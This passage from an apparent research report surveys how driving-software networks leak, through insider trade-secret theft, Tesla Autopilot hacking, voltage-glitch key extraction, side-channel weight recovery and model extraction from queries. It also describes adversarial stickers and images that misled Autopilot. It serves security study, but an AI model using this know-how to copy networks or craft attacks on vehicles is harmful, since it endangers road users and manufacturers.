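The recruitment WeRide alleged was quite different from a bribe. Jing Wang was building a company, and Huang's reward was a place among its founders. Ordinary hiring can have a similar effect without anyone asking for files. Tesla complained that at least five former members of its Autopilot team had gone to XMotors, including a vice-president who had worked with Cao. But Tesla never sued the company, and Cao said in his statement on the settlement that nobody at XMotors had asked him for Tesla's information.

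The indictments of Wang and Levandowski each describe an employee using his own access, and neither describes an outsider tricking an employee. Both charge that the defendant obtained trade secrets "by fraud, artifice, and deception". That phrase comes from the federal statute on trade-secret theft, so it could mislead a person looking for evidence of deception.

Trade-secret cases are also unlikely to reveal deceived employees. The owner needs someone to sue, and a deceived employee may not know who received the files, or that anything went wrong. None of these seven cases involves a deceived employee, so they can't serve as precedents for Lou and colleagues' social-engineering route. But this is only weak evidence that nobody has deceived driving-software staff.

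An outsider who finds a company's code on a badly configured server does not need to bribe or deceive anyone. Such accidental exposure would seldom appear in trade-secret litigation unless somebody used the code and the owner noticed. The closest example in these cases is the video call between Valeo and Nvidia, in which Valeo's staff recognized their own source code on the screen. That accident revealed the theft to Valeo but did not give an outsider the code.

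### Why the known thieves are rivals

None of the cases shows weights, or even source code, reaching someone who meant to attack a vehicle. Where the motive is clear, the person wanted the material for a new job or a new company. This could mean that commercial theft is much more common than theft for an attack, or only that it is much easier to notice.

Both are probably true, and how employers discovered these cases suggests that the second matters a great deal. Apple examined Wang's activity after he resigned. Tesla discovered Cao's copying after he had gone to a competitor. Moniruzzaman was exposed by a video call with his old colleagues. An engineer who stayed in his job and quietly gave a copy to someone with no product to sell would have given his employer none of these reasons to look.

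Even a company that suspects theft may have trouble proving that anyone used its software. WeRide's main difficulty at the injunction stage was showing that AllRide's driving system contained the stolen code, according to Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*. A company can at least examine a rival's product, but an attacker who used stolen code to find a weakness might leave no evidence except an odd braking incident.

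The lack of a publicly known case is only weak evidence that no such theft has happened. Suppose five engineers had passed driving software to people planning attacks, and each theft had an independent one-in-ten chance of becoming publicly known. The probability that none would be known is 0.9⁵, or 59%. A few such thefts could therefore have gone unreported, but hundreds would be unlikely to.

Plaintiffs can also exaggerate in court filings. Tesla feared that Cao's new employer would get code that had cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, but two years of litigation produced no public evidence that it had. The lawsuits involving Uber, XMotors' new engineer, Nvidia and AllRide all ended in settlements, so there was no verdict on the disputed facts about use. Mint's *Theft of trade secrets is on the rise* reports that US companies and other plaintiffs filed about 1,500 federal trade-secret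 cases in 2025, 20% more than the year before. That figure covers every industry and doesn't show how often driving software is among the secrets.

### Access limits, logs and their failures

The same documents contain security details that companies rarely publish. In April 2018, about 5,000 of Apple's more than 135,000 full-time employees were allowed to know about the car project, and about 2,700 could use one or more of the project's confidential databases. Tesla restricted access more tightly. Of its roughly 45,000 employees, about 800 could see the firmware source code, 200 could see some part of the Autopilot code, and only 40 could see the neural-network code. Tesla's head of artificial intelligence personally approved access to the neural-network code.

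Such limits make an outsider's task harder. If only 40 people can open the code, most employees have nothing useful to disclose, whatever an outsider says or offers. But the limits offer little protection against those 40 people. Cao was one of them, and his job required access to all three repositories. Wang's access was broad for the same reason. Google's engineers had to request a username and password for the hardware server, but this did not keep out the head of the LiDAR team.

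Companies also relied on employees' promises. Wang signed a confidentiality agreement, attended training on secrecy and took a yearly course on business conduct. Tesla prohibited employees from keeping confidential files in services such as iCloud. Cao maintained that managers routinely let people store work on personal devices despite the rule, and his own backups continued for months. Steptoe recommends technical measures that stop employees from connecting to personal devices or cloud storage. These measures would also help against bribery and deception, because they limit what an employee can send out, whatever the reason.

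Access logs revealed the copying too late to prevent it. The indictment of Wang mentions only one review by Apple, in May 2018, after he had left with the code. Foley & Lardner's *USA v. Wang*, a law firm's commentary, nevertheless treats his narrow escape as proof of the value of Apple's "periodic reviews". By Tesla's own account, Cao began backing up entire repositories in March 2018 and nobody noticed until late February 2019, about eleven months later, which was plenty of time to pass on a copy. Steptoe, another law firm, still concludes that Tesla's security measures mostly worked, because the company sued within about two months of his departure. Valeo carried out its forensic audit only after the video call.

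A log could stop a theft only if a person or an automatic alarm reacted while the files were still being downloaded. Levandowski's 14,000 downloads in a day would have been a good reason to react. According to Mint, Google now has its engineers do their most sensitive work in rooms where outside computers and phones are forbidden. A driving company could similarly keep finished weights on servers where engineers can run and test a network but can't download it, although the vehicles would still need a copy.

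## Reverse engineering of production cars

The engineers in those cases could copy source code, but the public accounts don't show any of them leaving with weights. Someone who buys a car already has its weights, because the car can't drive itself without them, but they are stored in a computer that the manufacturer built to resist inspection. To use them, the buyer must get into that computer and then convert its files into a network that ordinary machine-learning tools can run. Researchers have published a good deal about getting in but much less about the weights, and almost all the work on weights concerns Tesla.

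### Full control of a Tesla in 2018

Sato and colleagues cite Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) as evidence that an outsider can gain full knowledge of a production system. The lab, part of the Chinese internet company Tencent, worked on a Model S with Autopilot hardware version 2.5 and software version 2018.6.1. In 2018 it had demonstrated a way to break into an Autopilot computer over Wi-Fi or the mobile network, which Tesla closed after the lab reported it. The lab had root access (full administrator rights) to the Autopilot computer in its test car.

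The team obtained almost everything an attacker would want except the source code. The firmware was unencrypted. The team could trace a camera image through the software, replace it with their own just before it reached a network, and read the network's output. They also steered the car with a gamepad, without restriction when it was parked or using adaptive cruise control at high speed.

The lab could also read the structure of the networks, and it published diagrams of two of them. One was a small network that detects from a fisheye camera whether the windscreen is wet, and the other was a much larger network for the forward cameras. The team was surprised to find that a single network handled most of the perception. Other routines took its outputs and kept histories of lanes, cars and other objects. In terms of Lou and colleagues' stack, the lab had found the detector's architecture and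 knew where the tracking took place. It didn't analyse the controller, which makes the driving decisions, because it reasoned that misleading the cameras would be enough to change the car's path. Its work therefore provides no evidence that anyone could recover a prediction model.

The lab doesn't report how long this took or what it cost. It says the work was hard partly because one of the compiled program's data structures took up more than 400 megabytes, down from nearly 900 in a version from the year before. The team warned that its reconstruction might not match Tesla's original design. Tesla had also renamed and improved at least one of the image-processing functions between versions, so an attacker would have to redo some of the work after an update.

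### "A black box to us"

Despite all this access, the lab wrote that "the entire neural network is regarded as a black box to us". It explained that Tesla had converted the network's calculations from 32-bit decimal numbers to 8-bit integers, and that some layers were Tesla's own designs, which existed in the car only as compiled code for the graphics processor.

The conversion alone would probably not stop a determined attacker. If the software stores each weight as a whole number of hundredths, 0.7374 and 0.7351 both become 74. An attacker can't recover the original digits from the 74 but doesn't need them, because the car also computes with the 74. Rounding does interfere with gradients, since a tiny change to the input often leaves every rounded value the same and the gradient comes out as zero. Machine-learning researchers commonly deal with this by computing the gradient as if there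 were no rounding.

The compiled layers are a bigger obstacle, because an attacker would have to work out what they calculate from processor instructions, which is possible in principle but slow. The lab describes looking for attacks that didn't require this, and doesn't describe trying it and failing. The study therefore shows that a skilled team with root access chose not to reconstruct the network, but it doesn't show that reconstruction is impossible.

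Instead, the team sent trial images to the car and read the results. Each trial took at least one second, which ruled out most published methods. The camera image has 1,280 by 960 pixels, or about 1.2 million, so estimating a single gradient by changing one pixel at a time would have taken more than 14 days. The team tried training a substitute network on the car's outputs, but this also needed too many trials.

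The method that worked starts with a group of random noise patterns, scores each of them on the car, and repeatedly moves them all towards the best ones found so far, without using gradients. The score was the wiper network's estimate, between 0 and 1, that the windscreen was wet. The search raised it from 0.0113 to 0.8204, above the roughly 0.25 that the team counted as a success, while the image looked almost the same to a person. The dry car's wipers started working very fast.

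The team could insert an image behind the camera and read the score to four decimal places, whereas a bystander sees only whether the wipers move. An attacker could still do the same preparation on their own car, and the lab stressed that neither the wiper attack nor the lane attack required root access to the car under attack. For the physical version of the wiper attack, the team showed patterns on a television screen and used the car's responses to guide the search.

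The attack on lane detection was even simpler. The team first tried to hide a real lane marking from the car, but this took patches that a driver would notice. It concluded that the lane detector was robust, perhaps because Tesla had trained it on many broken and partly hidden lines. The team then tried to create a false lane, and the network detected one from a few small marks. With Autosteer on, small stickers on the road at an intersection led the car into the lane for oncoming traffic. The lab does not report optimizing the stickers.

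Tencent Keen Security Lab's web summary of *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* includes Tesla's replies. The company said that its 2017 and 2018 security updates had fixed the main vulnerability behind the gamepad demonstration, and that it had never seen a customer affected by any of the research. It called the lane result "not a real-world concern" because a driver can override Autopilot at any time and should be ready to. That defence depends on an attentive driver, which a driverless taxi lacks. In these replies, Tesla didn't address whether outsiders could copy the networks.

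### Getting in through the hardware

The lab had entered the car through software bugs, which Tesla could fix with an update, but weaknesses in a chip are harder to fix. Current driving computers rely on secure boot, in which a small program built permanently into the chip checks the digital signature of the next program before running it. Each program then checks the next until the driving software starts. According to Keysight (2024), a separate security system controls this process on Autopilot hardware 3, which Tesla introduced in 2019, and verifies all the software that the main chip loads afterwards.

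Researchers have broken such chains with fault injection. They briefly disturb a chip, for example through its power supply, so that it skips an instruction or executes it incorrectly. If that instruction was supposed to reject an unsigned program, the chip may run the program instead. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) reports that the simplest equipment costs tens of dollars and that one successful fault is enough when it hits a decision on which the other protections depend.

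*The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* (Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues, 2021) is an early study of a chip used in cars, the Nvidia Tegra X2. Tesla used the chip in Autopilot, and Mercedes-Benz used it in its infotainment system. With cheap equipment, the researchers ran their own code at the highest privilege level and extracted the chip's first startup program, along with keys that decrypt later ones. They worked on a developer kit rather than a car, so they had no driving networks to extract. Nvidia reproduced the attack and said that its newer Tegra chips contain countermeasures, but Bittner and colleagues note that firmware updates can't easily prevent the attack on older ones.

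A 2025 Chaos Computer Club talk, *Making the Magic Leap past NVIDIA's secure bootchain*, described another flaw in those older chips. The speaker had started with a headset, but the flaw is in the permanent startup program of every Tegra X2, so nobody can patch it, and the same exploit works on Autopilot hardware 2 and 2.5. The talk's description mentions control of the computer but doesn't mention the neural networks. Cars with this hardware are still on the road, but anyone who extracted their networks would learn little about a Tesla with newer hardware and software.

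### A board from a scrap dealer

Three doctoral students at the Technical University of Berlin used fault injection on Tesla's own chips. They presented their attack on Autopilot hardware 3 at the 2023 annual congress of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association. According to the talk's abstract, they gained root access and could extract arbitrary code and user data. They also obtained cryptographic keys, including the unique key each computer uses to identify itself to Tesla's servers. The abstract mentions that Tesla's security protects its machine-learning models from competitors, but it doesn't list models among the things the team extracted.

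Students in Berlin hacked Tesla's Autopilot with equipment that cost about 600 euros (Gelo, 2023, *Tesla's Autopilot hacked by German students*). They also recovered a video that the car's previous owner had deleted. The Berliner's *Berlin students hack Tesla's autopilot mode* reports that they bought the circuit board from a local scrap dealer, and remarks on how easy the hack was.

Neither figure accounts for skill. The group had already published work on fault injection against AMD processors in 2022 and had broken into Tesla's infotainment computer earlier in 2023. For its later work on hardware 4, greentheonly, an independent researcher who has studied Autopilot for years, supplied hardware and answered questions. Tencent Keen Security Lab had cited his posts on the hardware in 2019. An attacker with 600 euros but no such background would have found the attack much harder in 2023. Publication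 narrows that gap because, as Breier and Hou point out, the first attacker on a family of chips may need weeks or months to study it, whereas a follower needs only the published procedure and the same equipment.

Aussiedlerbote's *Berlin researchers hack Tesla's autopilot*, which relays an article in the magazine *Der Spiegel*, reports that the attack isn't practicable outside a laboratory, so hardly anyone could use it on a stranger's parked Tesla. This is more reassuring about sabotage than about copying the models, because an attacker who wants to copy them can work on any board of the same type without touching the victim's car. The same article says that competitors could use the information to replicate a significant part of an autopilot system.

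The group later repeated the attack on hardware 4, which Tesla introduced in 2023. In the slides of their talk *Glitching AP4*, Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues describe it as mostly the same attack and report finding no new countermeasures. On the single chip they measured, 292 of 60,083 attempts succeeded, or about one in 200. This low rate is no great obstacle, since a failed attempt takes little time.

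### Weights that only the accelerator can read

When Keen worked on its Model S, root access was enough to read any file on the computer. Tesla has since added protection. Kühnapfel and colleagues list the storage as unencrypted in hardware 2 and 2.5 and encrypted in the newer computers. The weights have their own second layer of encryption.

The Autopilot computer downloads the weights from Tesla in encrypted form, along with their encryption key, which is itself encrypted so that only the intended computer can decrypt it. The computer stores the key under another layer of encryption that depends on a secret inside its chip. When the car needs the network, protected processors unlock the key and decrypt the weights inside a secure area of memory that belongs to the accelerator, the part of the chip that runs neural networks. According to the slides, the decrypted weights never leave this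 area. The main processor can make the accelerator run the network but can't read the weights.

An intruder with root access to the main processor would therefore find only an encrypted file. But the design also has to keep the key secret, and the researchers list the weight encryption key among the things an attacker can extract, along with the key that identifies the computer to Tesla. They also list the key for the encrypted storage, but with a question mark. Two deeper keys, which the chip uses to derive or protect other keys, "seem to be safe". The researchers advise designers to handle keys in hardware slots wherever possible, so that the chip can use the keys but no program can read them.

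Anyone with both the weight encryption key and the encrypted file should in principle be able to decrypt the weights outside the car. The researchers seem to agree, since they conclude that the attack threatens Tesla's intellectual property, "especially weights". They add that third parties could use this access to look for vulnerabilities, including adversarial attacks on the networks.

But the slides contain no decrypted weights and no attack prepared with them, and the abstract of the 2023 talk contains no claim of either. The group's peer-reviewed paper is *Three Glitches to Rule One Car* (Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues, 2025). Breier and Hou cite it for the compromise of all the computing subsystems in a connected electric vehicle, but control of the computers doesn't establish what happened to the weights. The talks are evidence that skilled outsiders could get the key, but not that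 they ever loaded Tesla's network on a machine of their own.

After decrypting the file, they would still have had to interpret it. Tesla designed the accelerator itself, so the file is presumably in a format for that chip, which public tools wouldn't recognize. They would have had to identify the layers, recover the order of the calculations and reproduce the image processing that comes before them, much as Keen would have had to in 2018. Since Tesla switched to a single network in 2024, they would have to do this for the whole driving system at once.

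A board from a scrapped car holds the software from the car's last update, which may be older than the version in the victim's car. To match the victim's version, an attacker would need newer weights and possibly a newer key. Both come from Tesla's servers, and Tesla could refuse to supply a board it knows is scrap. An attacker who owns a working Tesla wouldn't have this problem, but would be risking a car worth many times the price of a used board.

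| Work | Computer and access | What the researchers obtained | What they report about driving weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent Keen Security Lab | Autopilot hardware 2.5 in a Model S; root access | Unencrypted firmware, network structure, inputs and outputs | Treated the network as a black box |
| Bittner and colleagues | Nvidia Tegra X2 on a developer kit; physical access | Startup code and decryption keys | Nothing; no driving software on the kit |
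| Chaos Computer Club, 2023 talk | Autopilot hardware 3; physical access, about 600 euros of tools | Root access, code, user data, keys | No extraction claimed |
| Kühnapfel and colleagues, slides | Autopilot hardware 4; physical access | Control of the startup process, keys | Encryption key listed as extractable; no decrypted weights shown |
| Chaos Computer Club, 2025 talk | All Tegra X2 chips, including Autopilot hardware 2 and 2.5 | Code execution at the highest privilege level | Nothing |

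### Recovered data and unlocked features

News reports about "hacked" Teslas often concern something other than the networks, such as the recovery of crash data. In one case, a Model S on Autopilot hit a parked truck, killing one person and injuring another. Tesla claimed in the resulting lawsuit that it couldn't find the crash data, and the plaintiffs' lawyers asked the hacker greentheonly for help. FlowingData's *Hacker accesses crash data against Tesla in $243m ruling*, quoting the *Washington Post*, reports that he opened a forensic copy of the Autopilot unit's contents on his laptop. Within minutes he found the data, marked for deletion, and confirmation that Tesla had received it moments after the crash.

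This shows that someone outside Tesla could read what an Autopilot computer had stored well enough to affect the outcome of a 2025 trial. He needed very little time, but only because the copy already existed and he had spent years learning what to look for. Crash records, however, are data that the network helped to produce, not the network itself. At best, recordings of this kind could help someone train a functional copy of the network, and a few seconds from before one accident would contribute little.

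Unlocking paid features is even further from extracting a model. *Jailbreaking an Electric Vehicle in 2023* (Werling, Kühnapfel and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack on Tesla's infotainment computer and gives activating software-locked features as one of the reasons for it. Engadget covered the work under the headline *Researchers reveal Tesla jailbreak that could unlock Full Self-Driving for free*. Even if the jailbreak did unlock Full Self-Driving, the car would only be running a program that Tesla had already installed. The owner would be allowed to use the network but would learn nothing about its weights.

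Many owners have done something similar without doing any research. According to Teslarati's *Tesla hits FSD hackers with surprise move* (2026), plug-in modules costing about 500 euros give the car false approval to run Full Self-Driving in countries where the authorities haven't allowed it, and more than 100,000 owners in China reportedly installed them. Tesla has responded by detecting the devices, warning owners and switching the feature off remotely, in some cases permanently.

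These modules do help an attacker who needs a car on which the feature runs, whether to watch how the network behaves or to search for an attack by trial on their own car, as Keen did. In most countries, buying a module is cheaper than importing such a car. Tesla's response shows that the company can detect some modifications remotely, but it might not notice if someone removed the computer and kept it offline.

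### Other makers' cars

Published work on other makers' cars has gained access to many of their computers, but not to their driving networks. *Back connect to the connected car* (Serdyuk, 2022) describes tests of the Volkswagen ID.3. Serdyuk's team started in February 2021 and sent Volkswagen its first vulnerability report that July. The flaws affected more than 120,000 electric cars and could give an attacker root access to the infotainment system and to ICAS1, one of the car's central computers. Those five months are one of the few published timings for this kind of work, and they cover finding the flaws but not reconstructing a neural network.

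Breier and Hou cite a study in which fault injection recovered a control unit's complete firmware image in about three days. They also examined ten published attacks on automotive components, including keyless entry systems, communication modules and vehicle computers. Seven of the ten used a debugging, programming, startup, diagnostic or update mechanism, and only four included an attack on a cryptographic computation. Encryption therefore protects a model's weights only if the device's service and startup functions are also secure.

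None of these studies extracted a LiDAR detector, a tracker and a predictor from a production vehicle, as Lou and colleagues' attacker would have to do, and none examined a robotaxi. Extracting models from a robotaxi may be harder or easier than extracting them from a Tesla. A robotaxi's computer is harder to obtain. However, Tesla has been a target for researchers for a decade and has had many reasons to improve its protection, while a maker that has attracted less attention may still store its networks as openly as Tesla did in 2018.

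In countries that apply UN Regulation No. 155, manufacturers must assess the cybersecurity risks of a new type of car before it can be approved. Breier and Hou note that the threats they must consider include debugging ports left over from development and the extraction of cryptographic keys. The regulation also lists the extraction of proprietary software. It doesn't require manufacturers to publish their findings, so an outsider can't tell from a car's approval how well the car protects its models' weights.

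### What the law allows researchers to do

Buying a product and taking it apart is generally a lawful way to learn a trade secret. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 states that reverse engineering is not an "improper means" of obtaining one. The European Union's 2016 trade secrets directive also allows people to study and disassemble a product they lawfully possess, unless a valid contract restricts them. The engineers in the court cases were in a very different position, because their employers had given them the files in confidence.

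American copyright law prohibits bypassing a technical lock, but the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions for three years at a time. Good-faith security research on cars first received one in 2015, and it was most recently renewed in 2024. The research must take place in an environment designed to avoid harm to the public, and its results must serve mainly to improve security or safety. Since 2022, the Justice Department has also told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research as computer hacking. This policy doesn't prevent a manufacturer from suing, and a later administration could withdraw it.

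These rules have little effect on someone who plans to cause a crash, which is a much more serious crime, but they do affect what researchers publish. Under the copyright exemption, researchers may not use or keep what they learn in a way that facilitates infringement. Whether copyright covers trained weights is unsettled, but a university group that had decrypted a manufacturer's network would have good reason not to publish the file, and perhaps not to mention having it. The absence of published Tesla weights is therefore only weak evidence that nobody has decrypted them.

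## Laboratory extraction of networks from chips and from their answers

Encryption protects stored weights, but a chip has to decrypt them before it can compute with them. An attacker who has the computer may therefore be able to work out the weights from the chip's power use or radio emission while the network runs, without finding the key. A physical by-product of computation that reveals something about the data is called a side channel. An attacker can also work only from the model's answers, by giving it inputs, recording the outputs, and using them to reconstruct or imitate the model. Researchers have tried both methods in the laboratory, where they know the true weights and can check how many they recovered correctly.

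### Guessing a weight from bit counts

Most of a network's work consists of multiplying inputs by weights and adding up the products. The chip adds them a few at a time and keeps a running sum z, which in the simplest case it updates once per weight:

z_(i+1) = w_i x_i + z_i, starting from z_0 = 0

Here x_i is an input and w_i is a secret weight. The chip stores the sum in binary, and the chip's power use and radio emissions depend slightly on the bits. Researchers usually assume this leakage is proportional to either the number of 1s in the new sum or the number of bits that flip when the new sum overwrites the old one.

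Suppose the running sum is 1, the secret weight is 3, and the attacker feeds in the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4. The new sums are 4, 7, 10 and 13. In binary these are 100, 111, 1010 and 1101, which contain 1, 3, 2 and 3 ones. The attacker can't see the sums but can measure a signal that rises and falls with these counts. For each possible weight, the attacker calculates the counts it would produce and correlates them with the measurements, where a correlation of 1 is a perfect match.

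| Guessed weight | Sums for inputs 1, 2, 3, 4 | Number of ones | Correlation with the measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 1, 2 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 3, 5, 7, 9 | 2, 2, 3, 2 | −0.17 |
| 3 | 4, 7, 10, 13 | 1, 3, 2, 3 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 5, 9, 13, 17 | 2, 2, 3, 2 | −0.17 |
| 5 | 6, 11, 16, 21 | 2, 3, 1, 3 | 0.64 |

The correct guess fits the measurements best, but the guess of 1 comes close, and a little noise in the four measurements could put it ahead. Real attacks therefore need many more measurements. The guesses 2 and 4 produce identical counts for any whole-number input, so if the weight had been 2, no number of measurements from this starting sum could have ruled out 4. Measurements from a different starting sum would distinguish them.

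After working out the first weight, the attacker can calculate the running sum and guess the next weight in the same way. After recovering a whole layer, the attacker can calculate its outputs, which are the known inputs for the next layer. A wrong guess can therefore cause errors in later guesses.

### Two Jetson boards

*BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to two Nvidia Jetson boards, small computers for devices such as drones and smart cameras. It assumes an attacker who has unrestricted physical access and knows the network's architecture and inputs. The attacker also has a second board of the same type, and can load networks with chosen weights onto it to learn when each weight affects the signal. The team removed the heat sinks and held a radio probe between components of the power supply next to the chip.

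The older board, the Jetson Nano, computed with 16-bit floating-point numbers. The team reports extracting 9,564 parameters from the first two layers of EfficientNet, an image classifier. This took up to 20 million traces, each the recorded signal from one run of the network. Collecting the traces took ten days, and aligning them in time took another day or two. The software then needed about six minutes to extract each weight. At that rate, a network with five million weights would take one machine 57 years, or 1,000 machines three weeks.

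On the newer board, the Orin Nano, which computed with 8-bit integers, the team recovered 316 weights, all in the first layer, from at most 3 million traces. An 8-bit weight has only 256 possible values, but from the second layer on, the chip adds four products in a single step, so the attacker has to guess four weights together from about 4.3 billion combinations. An attacker who can make three of the four inputs zero has only one weight to guess, but Horvath and colleagues had not established that this was possible for deeper layers. They judged that extracting a complete network was beyond their own computing resources but within those of a well-funded company or state.

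A follow-up, *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026), needed far fewer measurements. It attacked the Orin Nano's Tensor Cores, the specialised circuits that larger networks normally use. These circuits apply the same weight to many inputs at once, so the researchers correlated the signal with the sum of all those bit flips instead of following a single calculation. They recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network, again by choosing inputs that isolated one weight at a time. The paper gives the average number of traces as 300,000 in one sentence and 100,000 in another. For one weight, combining three such signals reduced the number to about 10,000.

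Both studies assumed that the attacker already knew the network's architecture. This is reasonable, since manufacturers often use published designs, and other side channels can help reveal the rest. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) describes an attack called Cache Telepathy, in which a program running on the victim's processor observes which parts of the processor's fast memory the network uses. The attack cut the number of possible architectures for VGG-16, a well-known classifier, from 5.4 trillion to 16. To try this on a car, an attacker would first have to get a program running on the same processor as the driving software.

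### An attacker with perfect measurements

A failed attack on a real board might have succeeded with better equipment. Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) removed this doubt in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* by simulating an attacker who reads every bit count without noise. Three members of the BarraCUDA team took part, so some of the method's critics helped develop it.

Even this attacker found deep networks hard to extract. Extracting an image classifier with eight layers and about 550,000 weights took 5,000 traces, and extracting VGG-11, which has 11 layers and 9.7 million weights, took 20,000. For ResNet-18, which has about 11 million weights but 21 layers, 200,000 traces were not enough. That attempt failed in the second-to-last layer after about 2,400 hours of GPU time, which would cost more than $5,000 to rent.

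Depth therefore seems to matter much more than the number of weights. In VGG-11, an approximate copy of the second layer took 500 traces, the third 1,000, the fourth 2,000 and the fifth 5,000. The deepest network in this series is still shallow by current standards.

The successful attacks produced functional copies, which classified images about as well as the originals. Exact recovery was much harder. In simulation, several layers of the eight-layer network still contained wrong weights after 150,000 noise-free traces, whereas the same kind of attacker can recover the complete key of AES, a standard cipher, from fewer than ten. The simulation also left out the parameters that rescale values between layers, and a real attacker would have to recover those too.

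### Rounding and repetition

Qaiss and colleagues trace the difficulty to two properties of neural networks, one of which is rounding. A 16-bit floating-point number holds only about three decimal digits, and the gap between neighbouring numbers widens as the numbers get larger. Between 8 and 16, the gap is 0.0078. If the running sum is 8 and the input is 0.01, a weight of 0.30 should add 0.0030 and a weight of 0.35 should add 0.0035. Both are less than half the gap, so the chip rounds the sum back to 8 either way. The attacker sees the same bits and can't tell which weight the chip used.

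They call this a collision, and they measured how often it happens between a true weight and the nearest other value. Rounding in the multiplication alone caused collisions for about 25% of inputs. The rate was about 50% by the second weight in a sum and approached 100% near the end of long sums, because the running total tends to grow while each product stays small. A cipher doesn't have this problem because it uses exact integer arithmetic and is designed so that a small change in the key scrambles the result.

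The other cause is that the data become less varied in the deeper layers. A classifier discards detail, such as the exact shade of a cat's fur, and keeps what helps it choose the label "cat". Many networks also set negative values to zero between layers. The attacker tells guesses apart by comparing their effects on different inputs, so a weight that keeps receiving the same few values gives the attacker little to compare. If a weight always receives zero, it never affects the sum, and no number of traces will reveal it. The copy will work without that weight as long as the network keeps receiving similar data.

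The choice of inputs helps the attacker to some extent. Ordinary images led to far fewer errors in deep layers than the random noise used in earlier studies. Image networks apply each weight at many positions in a picture, and the researchers could extract VGG-11 only when they chose, for each weight, the position with the most varied inputs. An attacker targeting a driving network could presumably use recorded traffic scenes from public datasets.

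The earlier hardware tests in BarraCUDA used randomly chosen weights, which can make deep layers look harder to extract than they are in a product. In simulation, such networks behaved quite differently from trained ones. Their values either grew too large for the number format or shrank towards zero, and by the fourth or fifth layer the attack got every weight wrong.

### Why a rough copy may be enough

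A network can still work normally with thousands of slightly wrong weights, whereas someone attacking a cipher needs the exact key because one wrong bit makes it useless. Rounding removes many small errors before they reach the next layer. Setting negative values to zero does too, since −0.20 and −0.21 both become 0.

Qaiss and colleagues also tested whether such copies were useful for preparing adversarial inputs. They altered images slightly to mislead the copy, then tried the altered images on the original. With a copy from 5,000 traces, the alterations worked about as often as those prepared with the original weights. They worked better than alterations prepared on a surrogate model, which the researchers had trained separately for the same task. This result matters most for vehicles, because an attacker who wants to cause one false forecast does not need an exact copy of the weights.

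Even a failed extraction can help the attacker, who can usually tell where it went wrong because the best guess stops standing out from the others. In tests on all three networks, the researchers kept the early layers they had recovered and trained the rest. The more layers they kept, the less training data they needed and the better the resulting attacks transferred to the original network.

All of these results came from noise-free measurements. With a small amount of noise, the number of traces needed for the eight-layer network rose from 5,000 to about 200,000. Doubling the noise raised it to about 400,000, and when the noise was doubled again, even 800,000 traces were not enough.

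Real noise is far greater than that. The researchers adjusted their simulation until it roughly matched the BarraCUDA results, which gave noise with a standard deviation of 850 bits. A 16-bit number can contain at most 16 ones, so the noise is more than 50 times the largest possible signal. Averaging reduces noise slowly, so an attacker would need more than 720,000 measurements of the same calculation to reduce it to a single bit.

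At that noise level, 12.24 million traces recovered exact values for only 33.9% of the first-layer weights and 1.74% of the second-layer weights in a trained EfficientNet. The matching run on random weights recovered about 86% and 76%. But in that run the researchers followed the BarraCUDA procedure and used the correct earlier weights, which a real attacker wouldn't have, at each step, even where the attack would have guessed them wrongly.

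| Experiment | Network and conditions | Traces | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horvath and colleagues, BarraCUDA | EfficientNet with random weights, Jetson Nano | Up to 20 million | 9,564 parameters in two layers |
| Horvath and colleagues, BarraCUDA | EfficientNet with random weights, Orin Nano | Up to 3 million | 316 weights in the first layer |
| Horvath and colleagues, Kraken | Two-layer network, Orin Nano | 100,000 or 300,000 on average | All 288 first-layer weights |
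| Qaiss and colleagues | Trained eight-layer network, simulated without noise | 5,000 | Functional copy |
| Qaiss and colleagues | Trained VGG-11, simulated without noise | 20,000 | Functional copy |
| Qaiss and colleagues | Trained ResNet-18, simulated without noise | 200,000 | Failed in the second-to-last layer |
| Qaiss and colleagues | Trained EfficientNet, simulated with realistic noise | 12.24 million | 33.9% of first-layer weights exact |

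### Copying a model from its answers

An attacker who can't measure the chip may still be able to copy the model from its answers to queries. The copy's accuracy is how often it gives the right answer, and its fidelity is how often it gives the same answer as the original, including the same mistakes. If both models classify 90 of 100 images correctly but have no errors in common, they agree on only 80 images. Accuracy is enough for a competitor who wants a working product, but an attacker needs fidelity because the attack depends on the original making a particular mistake.

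For a detection model, fidelity also depends on how closely the copy's boxes match the original's. A copy whose boxes were within 10 centimetres would be very good by most standards, but in the parked-car example, an error of that size in the newest box could move the forecast by 70 centimetres, almost half a car's width.

An attacker can recover some networks exactly from their answers. For example, the output of the tiny network y = 3 × max(0, 2x − 1) is 0 until x reaches 0.5 and then rises by 6 for every unit of x. An attacker who finds the bend and measures the slope can write down y = 6 × max(0, x − 0.5), which has different weights but gives the same answer for every input. A larger network of this type has one such bend for each internal unit, and researchers have recovered whole networks by locating the bends and working out which unit causes each.

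This requires very precise outputs, because the bends in a large network lie close together and the attacker has to measure slopes over tiny distances. In the example, the outputs at x = 0.600 and x = 0.601 are 0.600 and 0.606. Rounding them to 16-bit floating-point numbers can change the difference of 0.006 by 8%, while the error with 64-bit numbers is negligible. According to Qaiss and colleagues, these attacks typically rely on 64-bit arithmetic and have succeeded only on relatively small or simple networks, so they don't apply to larger image networks that compute with 16 bits. In 2026, Coqueret and colleagues extended the method to other types of network, but their version uses radio emissions to detect which internal units are active, so the attacker again needs physical access.

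An attacker can make an approximate copy without any of this by training a new network on enough of the model's answers. Tencent's researchers found that even that approach took too many trials on their Tesla.

The three driving models should differ a lot in how easily an attacker could copy them this way. For a simple tracker, one answer may be enough. If the tracker's predicted position for the parked car was −3.0 metres, the new box is at −2.6 and the tracker reports −2.8, it has corrected by half the difference, which gives the attacker the constant. A prediction model's inputs are also fairly small. Five past states of seven numbers each, for 20 objects, come to 700 numbers, compared with 90,000 for a detector's point cloud of 30,000 points. This suggests that copying a predictor would take far fewer examples than copying a detector, unless the predictor also receives maps or a detector's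 internal data.

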